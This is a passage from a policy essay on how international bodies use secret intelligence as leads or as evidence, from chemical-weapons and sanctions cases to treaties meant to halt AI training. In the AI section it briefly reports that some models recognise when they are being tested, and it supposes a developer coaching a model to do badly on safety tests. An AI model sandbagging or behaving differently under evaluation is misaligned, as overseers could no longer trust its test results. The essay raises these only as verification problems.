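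The report uses the phrase "for lead purposes" for public information that helped the team decide which incidents to pursue. Information from governments had a larger role, as part of the basis for the conclusions, together with interviews with 20 people, laboratory results, munition fragments and satellite images. The team wrote that it had checked the material's authenticity, assessed the reliability of its sources and looked for corroboration from separate ones.

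But the team based its conclusions on all the information "as a whole", so it is hard to tell whether they would hold without what governments supplied. Soil samples can prove there was sarin on the ground, but not that the aircraft took off from Shayrat airbase. An outside reader cannot easily tell how much of the evidence about the airbase came from governments, and the report has an annex headed "Redacted paragraphs".

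Syria refused to meet the team or let it visit the site, but the team drew no adverse inference from this when it decided who had carried out the attacks. That was sensible, because a refusal does not show who carried out an attack, even when the refusal is itself a breach, as North Korea's was.

### The objections and the team's answer

In a paper circulated at the United Nations (2020), apparently by Russia, the team's opponents called its conclusions "entirely predictable". They claimed that Western countries had imposed the team on the OPCW in violation of the convention, and complained of the "doubtful reliability" of its information. According to a United Nations (2020) document, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW had alleged that a member state took a direct part in the separate fact-finding mission on Douma, and that almost all the experts who visited Douma were kept out of drafting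 the report.

The team replied that it had legal authority because the convention lets the conference decide any question about the convention and obliges the staff to carry out the conference's decisions. Syria had also alleged that armed groups faked chemical attacks to discredit the government, and the team treated this as one of four scenarios to test. It received the names of people who had supposedly staged attacks but found no evidence linking them to the three incidents.

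Testing the accused state's own explanation answers a charge of bias better than assuring critics that the staff checked their sources, because critics who distrust the staff will not believe them. The team also offered several times to meet Syrian officials to discuss its progress and working methods. Syria should have accepted, but a meeting might not have let it see what the 16 governments had supplied. The complaint about sources therefore has some merit, even though the people making it had obvious reasons to discredit the report.

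### From the report to the suspension

According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the report was the first in which OPCW staff formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council took up the report in July 2020 and gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, but Syria did not comply.

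In April 2021 the conference of member states suspended some of Syria's treaty rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria lost its vote in the conference and the Council and could no longer stand for the Council or hold any office, the Oman Observer reported. The suspension would last until members decided that Syria had fully declared its chemical weapons and the facilities that made them. It was the first time the organisation had punished a member in this way, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

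The team's finding led to the demand, and Syria was penalized for not meeting it. A state with no view on the Su-22 could still see that Syria had not produced the declaration. But the demand assumed that Syria had weapons to declare, and for the Ltamenah attacks that assumption came from the team's finding.

The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" since the fall of Bashar al-Assad, DW reported. A day earlier, President Trump had said he would take Syria off the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). The decision also rewarded Syria's willingness to destroy hidden stockpiles of toxic munitions, according to the Associated Press account in Newsday. The stockpiles confirm that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they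 do not show who the pilot over Ltamenah was.

### Why an inspection needs less proof than a finding

Both treaties make it easier to open an inspection than to find a breach. Their councils normally need the votes of two-thirds of all members to decide a matter of substance, which would include finding a breach.

| | Test-ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on an inspection | 30 of 51 must approve it | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 stop it |
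| Votes for a finding of breach | 34 of 51 | 28 of 41 |

How strong the evidence must be to justify an inspection depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the accusation is true, B the benefit of inspecting a guilty state and C the harm of inspecting an innocent one. An inspection is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, so p must be greater than C ÷ (B + C). If B is 19 and C is 1, a probability above 5% is enough. If punishing an innocent state does as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, a penalty requires a probability above 50%. These numbers are invented, but the threshold for an inspection stays lower as long as an unnecessary visit does much less harm than an undeserved penalty.

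An inspection based on a mistake can also correct it, because the inspectors may bring back samples that clear the accused state, whereas a wrong finding may stand for years.

Managed access keeps C low by protecting the state's other secrets. Penalties for abuse discourage governments from demanding inspections merely to harass a rival. If a request is frivolous, the test-ban Council can make the state that filed it pay for the preparations and can suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the Council.

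A low threshold is harder to defend when no inspection follows. The Investigation and Identification Team could not go to Ltamenah, so it had to rely on samples, witnesses and government information obtained by other means. "Reasonable grounds" would have been more than enough to justify sending inspectors to Shayrat airbase. Without an inspection, the same standard had to support the finding on which the Council based its demand to Syria.

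## What the cases share, and whether a decision-maker can ignore what it knows

The table compares the main cases. The last column covers accusations, or parts of them, for which nobody found independent evidence.

| Case | Who received the secret | Who decided | What the accused party saw | Independent evidence | Result where there was none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia tribunal, Rule 70 | Prosecutor | Trial judges | Every exhibit, but not the leads | Witnesses and documents the prosecutor found | She asked for consent or did without |
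| International Criminal Court, Lubanga | Prosecutor | Trial judges | Similar material from other sources | Substitutes that the judges doubted were enough | Judges halted the trial for five months |
| UN panel on North Korea | Panel of experts | Committee of states | An allegation from an unnamed state | Missile debris, satellite images | The panel printed the claim with its label |
| Kadi | UN committee | The committee, then EU authorities | A summary of reasons | None that the EU could produce | EU judges annulled the freeze |
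| North Korea, 1993 | Nuclear agency's staff, then its Board | Board | The agency's doubts and the sites it wanted to visit | Plutonium and waste samples | The Board ruled on the refusal of access |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | A few inspectors | Security Council | Inspections and public reports | A box of papers, and otherwise very little | Inspectors reported that they had found nothing |
| Syria, Dair Alzour | Nuclear agency's staff | Board | A public American briefing, the agency's questions | Uranium particles | The Board ruled partly on other states' information |
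| Iran, 2025 | Nuclear agency's staff | Board | Some of the documents and photographs | Uranium at three of four sites | Conclusions on the fourth rested mainly on documents |
| Syria, Ltamenah | Chemical weapons investigators | Council and conference of states | A report with redactions | Samples, munition fragments, witnesses | Investigators relied on all their information together |

When judges decided, the side relying on secret information usually suffered if it lacked evidence that the accused could see. Moreno-Ocampo lost his trial date, and the EU lost its freeze on Kadi's money. Governments usually based their decisions on other grounds, such as a refusal of access or an overall assessment that combined samples with intelligence. This difference is to be expected, since judges have to give reasons and the governments that supply them with secrets have no vote in the decision.

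Nine cases are too few to prove a rule, and Iraq does not fit this one. No court supervised Blix's inspectors, yet they kept intelligence out of their findings more strictly than most of the other bodies did, because Blix thought nobody would believe them otherwise. His restraint did not bind the governments on the Security Council, which had their own intelligence and opinions.

All the lead-only rules assume that an official who has used a secret to decide where to look can put it out of her mind when she decides what is true.

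### Spanish Banks and "acute amnesia"

Europe's top court considered this assumption in a dispute about bank charges. In 1987 the European Commission, which enforced competition law for the European Community, began sending several Spanish banks requests for information. In March 1988 the banks and their association sent the Commission a notification, a form on which firms described an agreement and asked for clearance or an exemption. The Commission had to pass copies of such papers to national authorities. Spain's competition directorate then brought a case against the banks under a Spanish law of 1963, and the banks complained that the Commission's papers had prompted it.

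The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 16 July 1992* (1992), usually called Spanish Banks, barred Spain from using the unpublished papers as evidence. The banks had supplied the information for the Commission's procedure, and their rights of defence would mean little if another authority could use it in a different one. Professional secrecy prohibited officials from using the papers for other purposes as well as from disclosing them. A firm that notified an agreement risked a fine for its past conduct in exchange for immunity for later conduct within the limits of the notification. Few firms would accept that exchange if Spain could use the notification to punish them.

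The accused banks had therefore supplied the information themselves. At the war crimes tribunals, confidentiality protected the governments that supplied the information, often at the expense of the accused.

The judges held that national authorities need not undergo "acute amnesia" about what they had read, a phrase borrowed from the Commission and the Spanish tribunal. Spanish officials could treat the papers as circumstantial evidence when deciding whether to open a case, but after that they could not rely on them in the preliminary investigation or in the decision. Rule 70 was looser, because a prosecutor could keep using a confidential recording throughout an investigation.

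The Spanish government objected that a bank could then put a fact beyond the reach of national law just by mentioning it to the Commission. The judges answered that Spain could still act on the fact if it proved the fact independently, using evidence gathered under Spanish law and its safeguards.

Suppose the form describes a dinner at which the banks fixed the fee for cashing a foreign cheque. An official may open a case, use her powers under Spanish law to demand the banks' records, and prove the agreement from the minutes of the dinner. She may not attach or cite the form. But she knows about the dinner, and probably who attended, and it is hard to see how she could draft her questions as if she did not.

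The Spanish tribunal had a similar difficulty. On 30 July 1992, two weeks after the judgment, one of its sections declared parts of the case file unusable as evidence, according to a later ruling published by CNMC, Spain's present competition authority. Somebody on the tribunal presumably had to read those parts to decide whether to exclude them.

### Experiments on judges

American courts presume that a trial judge who hears inadmissible evidence will disregard it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), tested this on 265 sitting judges at five judicial education conferences. They wrote seven short cases and randomly divided the judges into groups. One group read only the admissible facts. The other read the same facts plus information they were legally required to ignore, and in most of the cases first ruled on whether to exclude it. Both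 groups then decided the case.

For cases in which judges ruled on the extra information, the right-hand column of the table counts only the judges who excluded it. The settlement case had two versions.

| Information to ignore | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award $1,396,000 | Average award $612,000 |
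| The plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award $808,000 | Average award $2,210,000 |
| The plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | 25 of 45 ruled for him (56%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| The sexual history of a woman alleging rape | 27 of 55 convicted (49%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| An injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award $778,000 | Average award $685,000 |
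| Admissions that prosecutors had promised not to use in sentencing | 78 months from all 12 | Average 85.9 months from 13 |
| What the police found in a car search | 11 of 46 found the grounds sufficient (24%) | 13 of 47 (28%) |
| A confession taken after police refused the suspect a lawyer | 9 of 51 convicted (18%) | 11 of 53 (21%) |

The case about the lawyer is closest to a dispute over secret intelligence. A consultant claimed that, over breakfast, a film studio's owner had promised him a producer's credit. A waitress thought she had overheard the promise, and the owner was in a coma. Some judges also listened in private to a tape on which the consultant told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Judges who ruled that the tape was privileged, and so had to ignore it, were still about half as likely to rule for the consultant as judges who never heard it.

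Those judges were not a random group, because a third of the judges who heard the tape had admitted it as evidence. But among all the judges who heard it, whether or not they admitted it, 10 of 36 (28%) ruled for the consultant, half the rate among judges who did not hear it. One judge added a box labelled "recuse self" to the answer sheet and ticked it.

Some of the other results are weaker. The difference over the fraud convictions was only marginally significant, and the sentencing result comes from 25 judges. The two null results also don't rule out smaller effects. In the car search case, the sample was large enough to detect a gap of 30 percentage points about 87% of the time, but a gap of 10 points only about 20% of the time.

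Wistrich and colleagues concluded that the information had influenced the judges without their noticing. The judges might instead have been able to ignore it and chosen not to, because they thought justice required using it. That could explain the rape case, or the verdicts against a consultant who had admitted that his claim was false. It does not explain the settlement case, since no sense of justice would lead a judge to award the same injured man less because he had asked for $175,000 and more because he had asked for $10 million.

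They were less sure why the judges did so well with the car search and the confession. Both cases involved constitutional rights, but the researchers doubted that judges took these more seriously than a lawyer's duty of secrecy. They suggested that judges were better at ignoring what they knew when an appeal court was likely to check the decision, as with a guilty verdict, than when review was unlikely or deferential, as with an award of damages. They said they would need more data to test this. If they are right, the nuclear agency's Board is badly placed to ignore secrets, because its governors vote without giving reasons and no court hears an appeal.

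The judges in the experiments spent a few minutes on invented cases. Someone deciding a real case has far more evidence and time, which might weaken the effect of one forbidden fact, but would also care more about getting the answer right, which might tempt them to use it. The experiments show that the danger exists, but not how large it would be for a group of ambassadors.

### Experiments on jurors

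Researchers have studied jurors much more often, usually by giving volunteers a written or filmed trial. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants and 175 tests. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and a judge's instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. Temple Law's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes the paper's description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". When a judge ruled disputed evidence admissible, the ruling drew attention to it and gave it a significant effect on verdicts.

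Instructions to disregard evidence worked better when the judge gave a reason, but for evidence that favoured the prosecution, they worked less well when the reason was that it had been obtained illegally. Jurors seem more willing to set aside evidence that may be false than evidence that is true but improper. Earlier experiments reviewed by Wistrich and colleagues fit this. People ignore information more easily if they do not need it to decide, if it is not vivid or upsetting, if they are not busy with other mental work and, most importantly, if something has cast doubt on it.

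Secret intelligence usually fails these tests. Decision-makers want it because the open evidence leaves a gap, it often concerns weapons or massacres, and it comes from a service they may trust. An instruction to disregard it is better if the stated reason is that the accused cannot test it, rather than that an ally objects, because the first reason gives decision-makers grounds to doubt the information itself.

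Later work has mostly confirmed the problem and started looking for remedies. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) reports two randomised experiments with mock jurors. In both, the judge's instruction alone did not significantly change the odds of a not guilty verdict, possibly, according to the paper, because the forbidden evidence had little effect to begin with. Convictions did fall with a package of four measures that made jurors suspicious of the evidence, gave them a substantive reason to disregard it, had them commit to doing so and asked them to advise future jurors.

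Fewer convictions are not necessarily the right result, though. The second experiment included jurors who had never heard the forbidden evidence. If jurors who received the package convicted less often than this group, the package made them more lenient than they would have been without the evidence. Psychologists are still testing such measures, most recently in *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2026).

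### What institutions do instead

Institutions can avoid relying on willpower by keeping the secret from the person who decides. Wistrich and colleagues made this their first recommendation, proposing that one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over documents while another decides the case, as some American federal courts already do. War crimes tribunals separate the prosecutor from the judges in much the same way, except when the judges have to read confidential files in a closed hearing.

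Separation protects the final decision better than it protects the investigation. An investigator who has heard a secret recording may stop looking once she has found what it led her to expect, and the judges then receive a one-sided file even though nothing in it is secret. Separation also fails if she tells them privately that she is sure. A governor who represents a country with a large intelligence service cannot be separated from what his own government has told him.

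As another safeguard, a body can require that its written reasons still support the finding without the secret information, as EU judges in effect did for Kadi. This catches a finding that has no open evidence behind it, but it is much less useful when the open evidence could support either result. The judges who heard the consultant's tape could have written plausible reasons for rejecting his claim, such as that the waitress might have misheard, and no reader could have told that the tape had decided the outcome.

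A body could use the experiments' method to check close cases. It could give the open record to a second group of qualified people who have not seen the secret and ask them for a decision. If the informed group finds a breach by nine votes to one and the uninformed group splits evenly, the secret probably had a large influence on the informed group's decision. The groups would be small, so the comparison would reveal only large differences. The uninformed group would also have to know nothing about where the case came from, which is difficult if newspapers have covered it.

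A court or ombudsperson who reviews the finding afterwards can do a similar job. A reviewer who has read only the open record judges the finding without the secret information in mind, as the EU's judges did in Kadi's case. A reviewer who has also read the secret information can test it, but then has the same trouble ignoring it. In both cases, review is most useful when the reviewer can overturn the finding, because that possibility gives the decision-maker a reason to check her own reasoning.

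### When nobody can see where the search began

If all this works, the secret stays with a few investigators, they find witnesses and samples, and the judges rule on those alone. The accused has seen all the evidence, but he may never learn why the investigators began investigating him.

American defence lawyers call one form of this "parallel construction". Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps and informants to other agents and police forces. The unit told them to conceal its role from defence lawyers, and sometimes from prosecutors and judges. Police might be told to watch for a certain lorry and find their own reason to stop it, such as a traffic offence. Any drugs they found were real evidence that the accused could examine, but the official account of how police found them was false.

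Concealing how evidence was found stops the accused from arguing that the search was unlawful. Under the test-ban treaty, for example, an accused state could object to an inspection request based on a sensor that foreign agents had buried on its territory, but it would not know to object if it believed that a satellite had made the discovery.

Keeping a tip secret also makes planted evidence harder to expose. If inspectors find uranium exactly where a hostile intelligence service told them to dig, the accused state can fairly ask whether that service put it there. Iran could suggest sabotage at Turquzabad because Netanyahu had named the place in a speech. If the tip had been secret, Iran would not have known whom to suspect.

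The Spanish banks could challenge the start of their case because they had written the papers themselves, but its origin was still hard to establish. According to what is evidently a ruling in the same case, published by CNMC, the directorate opened the case on 29 September 1988 after making its own inquiries during the previous year. That was also six months after the banks notified the Commission, so the dates fit both the directorate's account and the banks' suspicion.

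In the car search experiment, judges had to decide whether a police officer had good enough grounds to open the boot. Those who knew that he had found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon there were hardly more likely to approve the search than those who did not. This suggests that judges can assess the grounds for a search fairly even after learning its result, provided that somebody tells them honestly what the grounds were.

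Telling the accused everything would defeat the purpose of a lead-only rule, and even telling him that there was a secret source may warn him that someone is listening. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent reviewer read how the inquiry began and to forbid investigators from inventing another account of it. The accused remains uninformed if investigators decline to explain why they came, but a false explanation would mislead the judges as well.

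### Corfu Channel and what a refusal proves

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 mines. Britain argued that it needed to secure them as evidence. In April 1949 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on the mines to establish what had damaged the ships. Albania could at least contest the search, because Britain had carried it out openly.

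Britain accused Yugoslavia of laying the mines with Albania's connivance, but the judges found the proof insufficient for such a serious charge. They then considered whether Albania must have known about the mines. Its control over its own waters did not prove that it knew, and did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But a state harmed in another's territory often cannot gather direct proof there, so the judges allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

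The inference rested on facts that both sides could examine. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and naval experts who visited the coast for the court concluded that lookouts must have noticed anyone laying the mines. By 11 votes to 5, the court held Albania responsible because it had known of the danger and warned nobody.

Britain also withheld information from the court. Albania argued that the destroyers had come to intimidate it, and the court asked Britain for the naval orders for the voyage, known as XCU. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders. The judges said they could not draw conclusions from the refusal that differed from what the actual events supported. They looked at how the ships had sailed, noted that the guns had pointed fore and aft as normal, and found the passage lawful by 14 votes to 2.

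The judges did not guess at the contents of the orders Britain refused to produce. This was generous to Britain, which knew whether the orders would have helped its case, but it was consistent with the other half of the judgment. Albania's control of the coast let the judges accept indirect proof, but they still needed evidence of lookouts and of a strait narrow enough to watch, whereas Britain's refusal left them without a document.

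How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent parties also refuse. In an invented example, inspectors think an accusation is 30% likely to be true, and a guilty state would turn them away nine times in ten. If an innocent state would do so six times in ten, because the site holds ordinary military secrets, a refusal raises the probability only to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42), or 39%. If an innocent state would refuse only once in ten, the probability rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. Managed access therefore also makes a refusal stronger evidence, because an innocent state has less reason to keep inspectors out when they agree to leave the radar set covered.

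A refusal can also be a breach in itself, as North Korea's was, whatever it proves about the accusation. The investigators who blamed the Syrian air force for using sarin at Ltamenah relied on other evidence and drew no inference from Syria's refusal to meet them.

The same reasoning applies to a government that accuses someone and will not show its proof. Intelligence services routinely protect good recordings as well as bad ones, so a refusal to play a recording is weak evidence of whether it exists. Under the rule in Kadi II, the decision-maker disregards the unproved claim.

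## Secret information in rules and proposals for halting AI training

People who draft agreements to halt AI training expect intelligence services to catch much of the cheating. The most complete text so far is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. It describes in detail how secret information would reach the people in charge, but leaves almost entirely open how they may use it in their rulings.

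### A limit that a small hidden cluster could break

The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² in advance and get them approved. Some past runs exceeded the ban's threshold, including the one for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

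MIRI's drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The drafters estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, 1,000 chips about 12 days, and 10,000 chips about 28 hours. They think that intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which the services might miss, could therefore break the ban in less than two weeks.

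*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes more cautiously that nobody can fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be hard to conceal. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. According to the paper, most of the rest are probably traceable too, which leaves about a million as a rough ceiling on the largest secret cluster.

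*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. A run that takes 12 days on a 1,000-chip cluster would then take more than three years, during which someone might reveal it.

### Where a tip would go

Under Article X of MIRI's draft agreement, states would keep using their satellites, intercepts and cyber tools to watch each other, within generally recognised principles of international law. They could pass what they learned to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's staff of inspectors and analysts. MIRI decided against giving this body its own intelligence service because it thought that would be unprecedented, and also unnecessary, since governments that fear superintelligence will spy on each other anyway.

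The other main source is insiders. An engineer could report hidden chips anonymously, and member states would have to offer asylum to both the engineer and the engineer's family.

MIRI had published an earlier version as a treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version gave more of the work to a central agency (*Article III* and *Article X*).

| | Earlier treaty draft | Draft agreement of November 2025 |
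|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others later |
| Vote needed for a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Inspectors | Officials of the agency, acceptable to the accused state and the accuser | Inspectors from approved lists, acceptable to the accused state and the accuser |
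| Assembly of all members | Yes, and it considers compliance matters | None |
| Separate American and Chinese verification | Not provided for | Yes, with access to everything the technical body holds |

Under the later draft, the Council needs consensus and no clause makes an accused member stand aside, so China alone could block an inspection in China, which it could not have done under the earlier draft. The United States could also block an inspection of an American laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, neither the accused state nor its accuser takes part in the decision.

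The drafters made this change because they expect that neither Washington nor Beijing would trust a verdict that its own analysts had not checked, so they built the agreement around the two countries' existing services. This is probably realistic, but it leaves the body that rules on secrets with little independence from the governments that supply them.

The later Article X also forbids the technical body to filter or withhold any information from the United States or China. If Japan told the body about a hidden Chinese cluster and asked it to keep the information from Beijing, the body could not agree. MIRI's drafters cite the originator principle, which the judges accepted in the Ojdanić case, as a useful model for protecting private information, but they do not reconcile it with this ban on withholding. A government that read the text carefully would give the technical body very little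 information about either superpower.

The rules on informants contain a similar conflict. The technical body must protect an engineer's identity and reveal it only when strictly necessary, but it must also hand over all the information it receives. The drafters may have meant identities to be an exception, but a Chinese engineer deciding whether to send a message would want that exception in writing.

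One good effect of the sharing rule is that an accused superpower sees the technical body's whole file, including anything that helps its defense. Other countries have no right to see the file. If the Council accused France, Article XI would entitle it to notice of the concern and a chance to explain itself, but not to the documents.

### What a ruling would rest on

A country that suspects another must notify it and the Council. The accused country then has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to provide clarification. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but MIRI's drafters shortened the period because digital developments spread so quickly. They think even five days may be too long.

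If the answer does not settle the matter, the Council decides whether there was a violation. It can then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Article XI does not set a standard of proof for any of this, require the Council to give reasons, or specify whether secret intelligence may support the decision or only serve as a lead. The technical body may hold "closed technical sessions", which might or might not include the accused country.

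Elsewhere, the wording seems to distinguish information from evidence, since a challenge inspection needs "credible information" while Protective Actions need "credible evidence". But the drafters define neither phrase, and they require less prior approval for the more serious step. An inspection requires the consent of both superpowers. A single country can launch a Protective Action, which may mean sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre, and the Council reviews it afterwards. Since the Council acts by consensus, a superpower that had taken such action could presumably block any finding against itself. Under the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, by contrast, an inspection is easier to obtain than a penalty.

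The country taking the action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but it does not have to publish its proof. A government could therefore destroy a foreign data centre with one intercepted call as its only evidence and still comply with the publication rules.

The drafters expect Protective Actions to be a last resort, after sanctions and diplomacy. They also argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty allows, so it is better to write down the limits. This is a reasonable defence of having the article, but it does not explain why the country that acted should be able to keep its evidence from everyone else once the danger has passed.

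Several other provisions would let the technical body stop training without ruling that anyone had cheated, and they may matter more in practice:

- A declared run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either can refuse, and the draft does not require reasons. An inspector whose government had briefed her in secret could block a run and never mention the briefing.
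- If the technical body cannot get enough assurance that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off. The chip owner therefore bears the burden of proof, much as the nuclear agency's Board may report a state whose declarations the agency cannot verify.
- The head of the technical body can lower the computing limits at once for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. If a secret report described a new method that made smaller runs dangerous, he could tighten the limit for every country without accusing one.
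- If monitoring of a declared run shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause until it decides that training may safely continue.

Using secret information to change a general limit seems much less troubling than using it to convict someone, since nobody has to answer an accusation when a limit changes. The inspectors' power to refuse is harder to defend, because it has the same effect on a developer as an adverse ruling and the developer would have nothing to rebut.

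The power to pause a worrisome training run is the draft's only trigger based on what a model can do. The evidence for a pause would be independent, because the technical body can demand saved copies of the unfinished model. But "worrisome" is so broad that a developer could hardly know in advance what would get its run paused.

### Evidence from the accused party's own computers

A secret tip matters less if inspectors can get reliable evidence from the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, separates what a state can learn alone from what it can learn with the other side's help. Satellites and spies can show roughly what a rival is doing, such as how much it is spending on chips and power stations, but they cannot reliably show what a particular computer is calculating. Used alone, they give a government a good idea of where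 to look but a poor basis for deciding whether a training run broke a limit.

Harack and colleagues propose that states fill the gap by installing simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a shared data centre whose equipment and software both sides have checked. The shared centre might rerun a sample of a declared job and report only whether the results matched. The inspecting state would learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the model. Both governments could rely on the result in a ruling because both had inspected the centre.

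This reverses the problem that the tribunals faced. The secrets at risk now belong to the accused party, and protecting them makes it easier to produce evidence that everyone can see.

Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to split training among many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Verification would cover only the data centres that states bring into the scheme, so somebody would still have to find the ones they leave out.

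*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats satellite images, infrared pictures, news reports and suppliers' records mainly as ways of locating hidden clusters, and recommends combining them with inspections of suspect sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that when a run is spread over many sites, the discovery of one may expose the whole operation. A network log found at that site would be evidence about the site itself, and inspectors could also use it as a lead to the others.

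MIRI's draft also bans some research, which is harder to detect than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers had worked out around half of the innovations in two leading models using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which would fit in a cupboard. He lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects.

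He explicitly offers some of his proposals only as sources of leads. He accepts that polygraphs are unreliable but suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. He takes the same view of testing models for unexplained improvements. Researchers cannot predict well how much a permitted change will improve a model, and some models now recognise when they are being tested. A sudden jump in ability would justify questioning the developer, but by itself it would not prove that anyone had done forbidden research.

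Scher also suggests search warrants approved by an international judge accepted by the host country. This would improve on MIRI's Council, because the judge could read the secret basis for a search while others decided the verdict. Paying informants, which he also proposes, carries more risk. The US securities regulator gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards on that scale would bring in valuable reports, but also some from people who mainly wanted the money. That risk is tolerable only if inspectors check every report before a council relies on it.

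### Proposals that depend on what a model can do

Among published proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) comes closer to basing a halt on what a model can do. Its recommended treaty would set a computing threshold, and models above it would undergo audits, including tests by people trying to make them misbehave. If government AI safety institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. Computing power would serve as the lead that prompts an audit, and the audit would supply the evidence for a pause.

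The proposal contains two different standards. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows if they determine that it does. A model that passes its tests without fully reassuring the institutes meets neither standard. Suppose an institute has also received a secret report that the developer coached such a model to do badly on the tests. If the developer must convince the institute, the report could decide the case without appearing in the reasons, because the institute need only say that it remains unconvinced. If the institute must instead establish the risk, it has to find out whether the coaching happened.

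Finke considers having a council of experts judge when a limit should end. The difficulties he finds would apply equally to a council that decided when to impose one. Governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts, for instance by caring more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and may resent the council for limiting their sovereignty. He assumes that members could not switch off each other's data centres, so a country that broke the agreement would mainly harm its own reputation. A ruling would then work only by persuading other governments. If it rested on a file that nobody outside the council could read, it would damage the accused country's reputation mostly among those who already distrusted it.

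### The EU AI Act: alerts and evaluations

The European Union already has a procedure for acting on warnings about particular models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties for the developer, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026.

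Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models. The panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or qualifies for the extra duties. It must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission can then demand documents and other information from the developer. If those are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model and ask for access to the source code.

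An alert mostly works as a lead. It opens an inquiry but has no legal consequence of its own. The Commission may order measures to reduce a systemic risk only where its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". By then the Office has run its own tests on the model, which the developer can also test. The Commission may also restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market.

The separation is looser in two places. After an alert, the Commission can decide that a model below the computing threshold belongs in the stricter category, so the panel's account of the facts may carry over into the decision. The Act also has no equivalent of the Yugoslavia tribunal's Rule 70. If a national intelligence service briefed a panel member, the panel could repeat the claim in its alert as its own suspicion. Readers would then see a respected scientist's name, whereas a sanctions panel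 would at least have attributed the claim to "a Member State".

The developer has reasonable protection against this. Before the Commission imposes a measure, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though in an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. It must send the developer preliminary findings before imposing a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, source code and national security. The EU's judges can review the decision, and after Kadi II the Commission could not defend it with information that it refused to show them.

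The EU AI Act does not expressly empower the Commission to stop a training run. Its strongest measures concern a model's availability on the European market, so they give the Commission little power over a developer that trains a model abroad and uses it only internally.

### Accusations about chips in China

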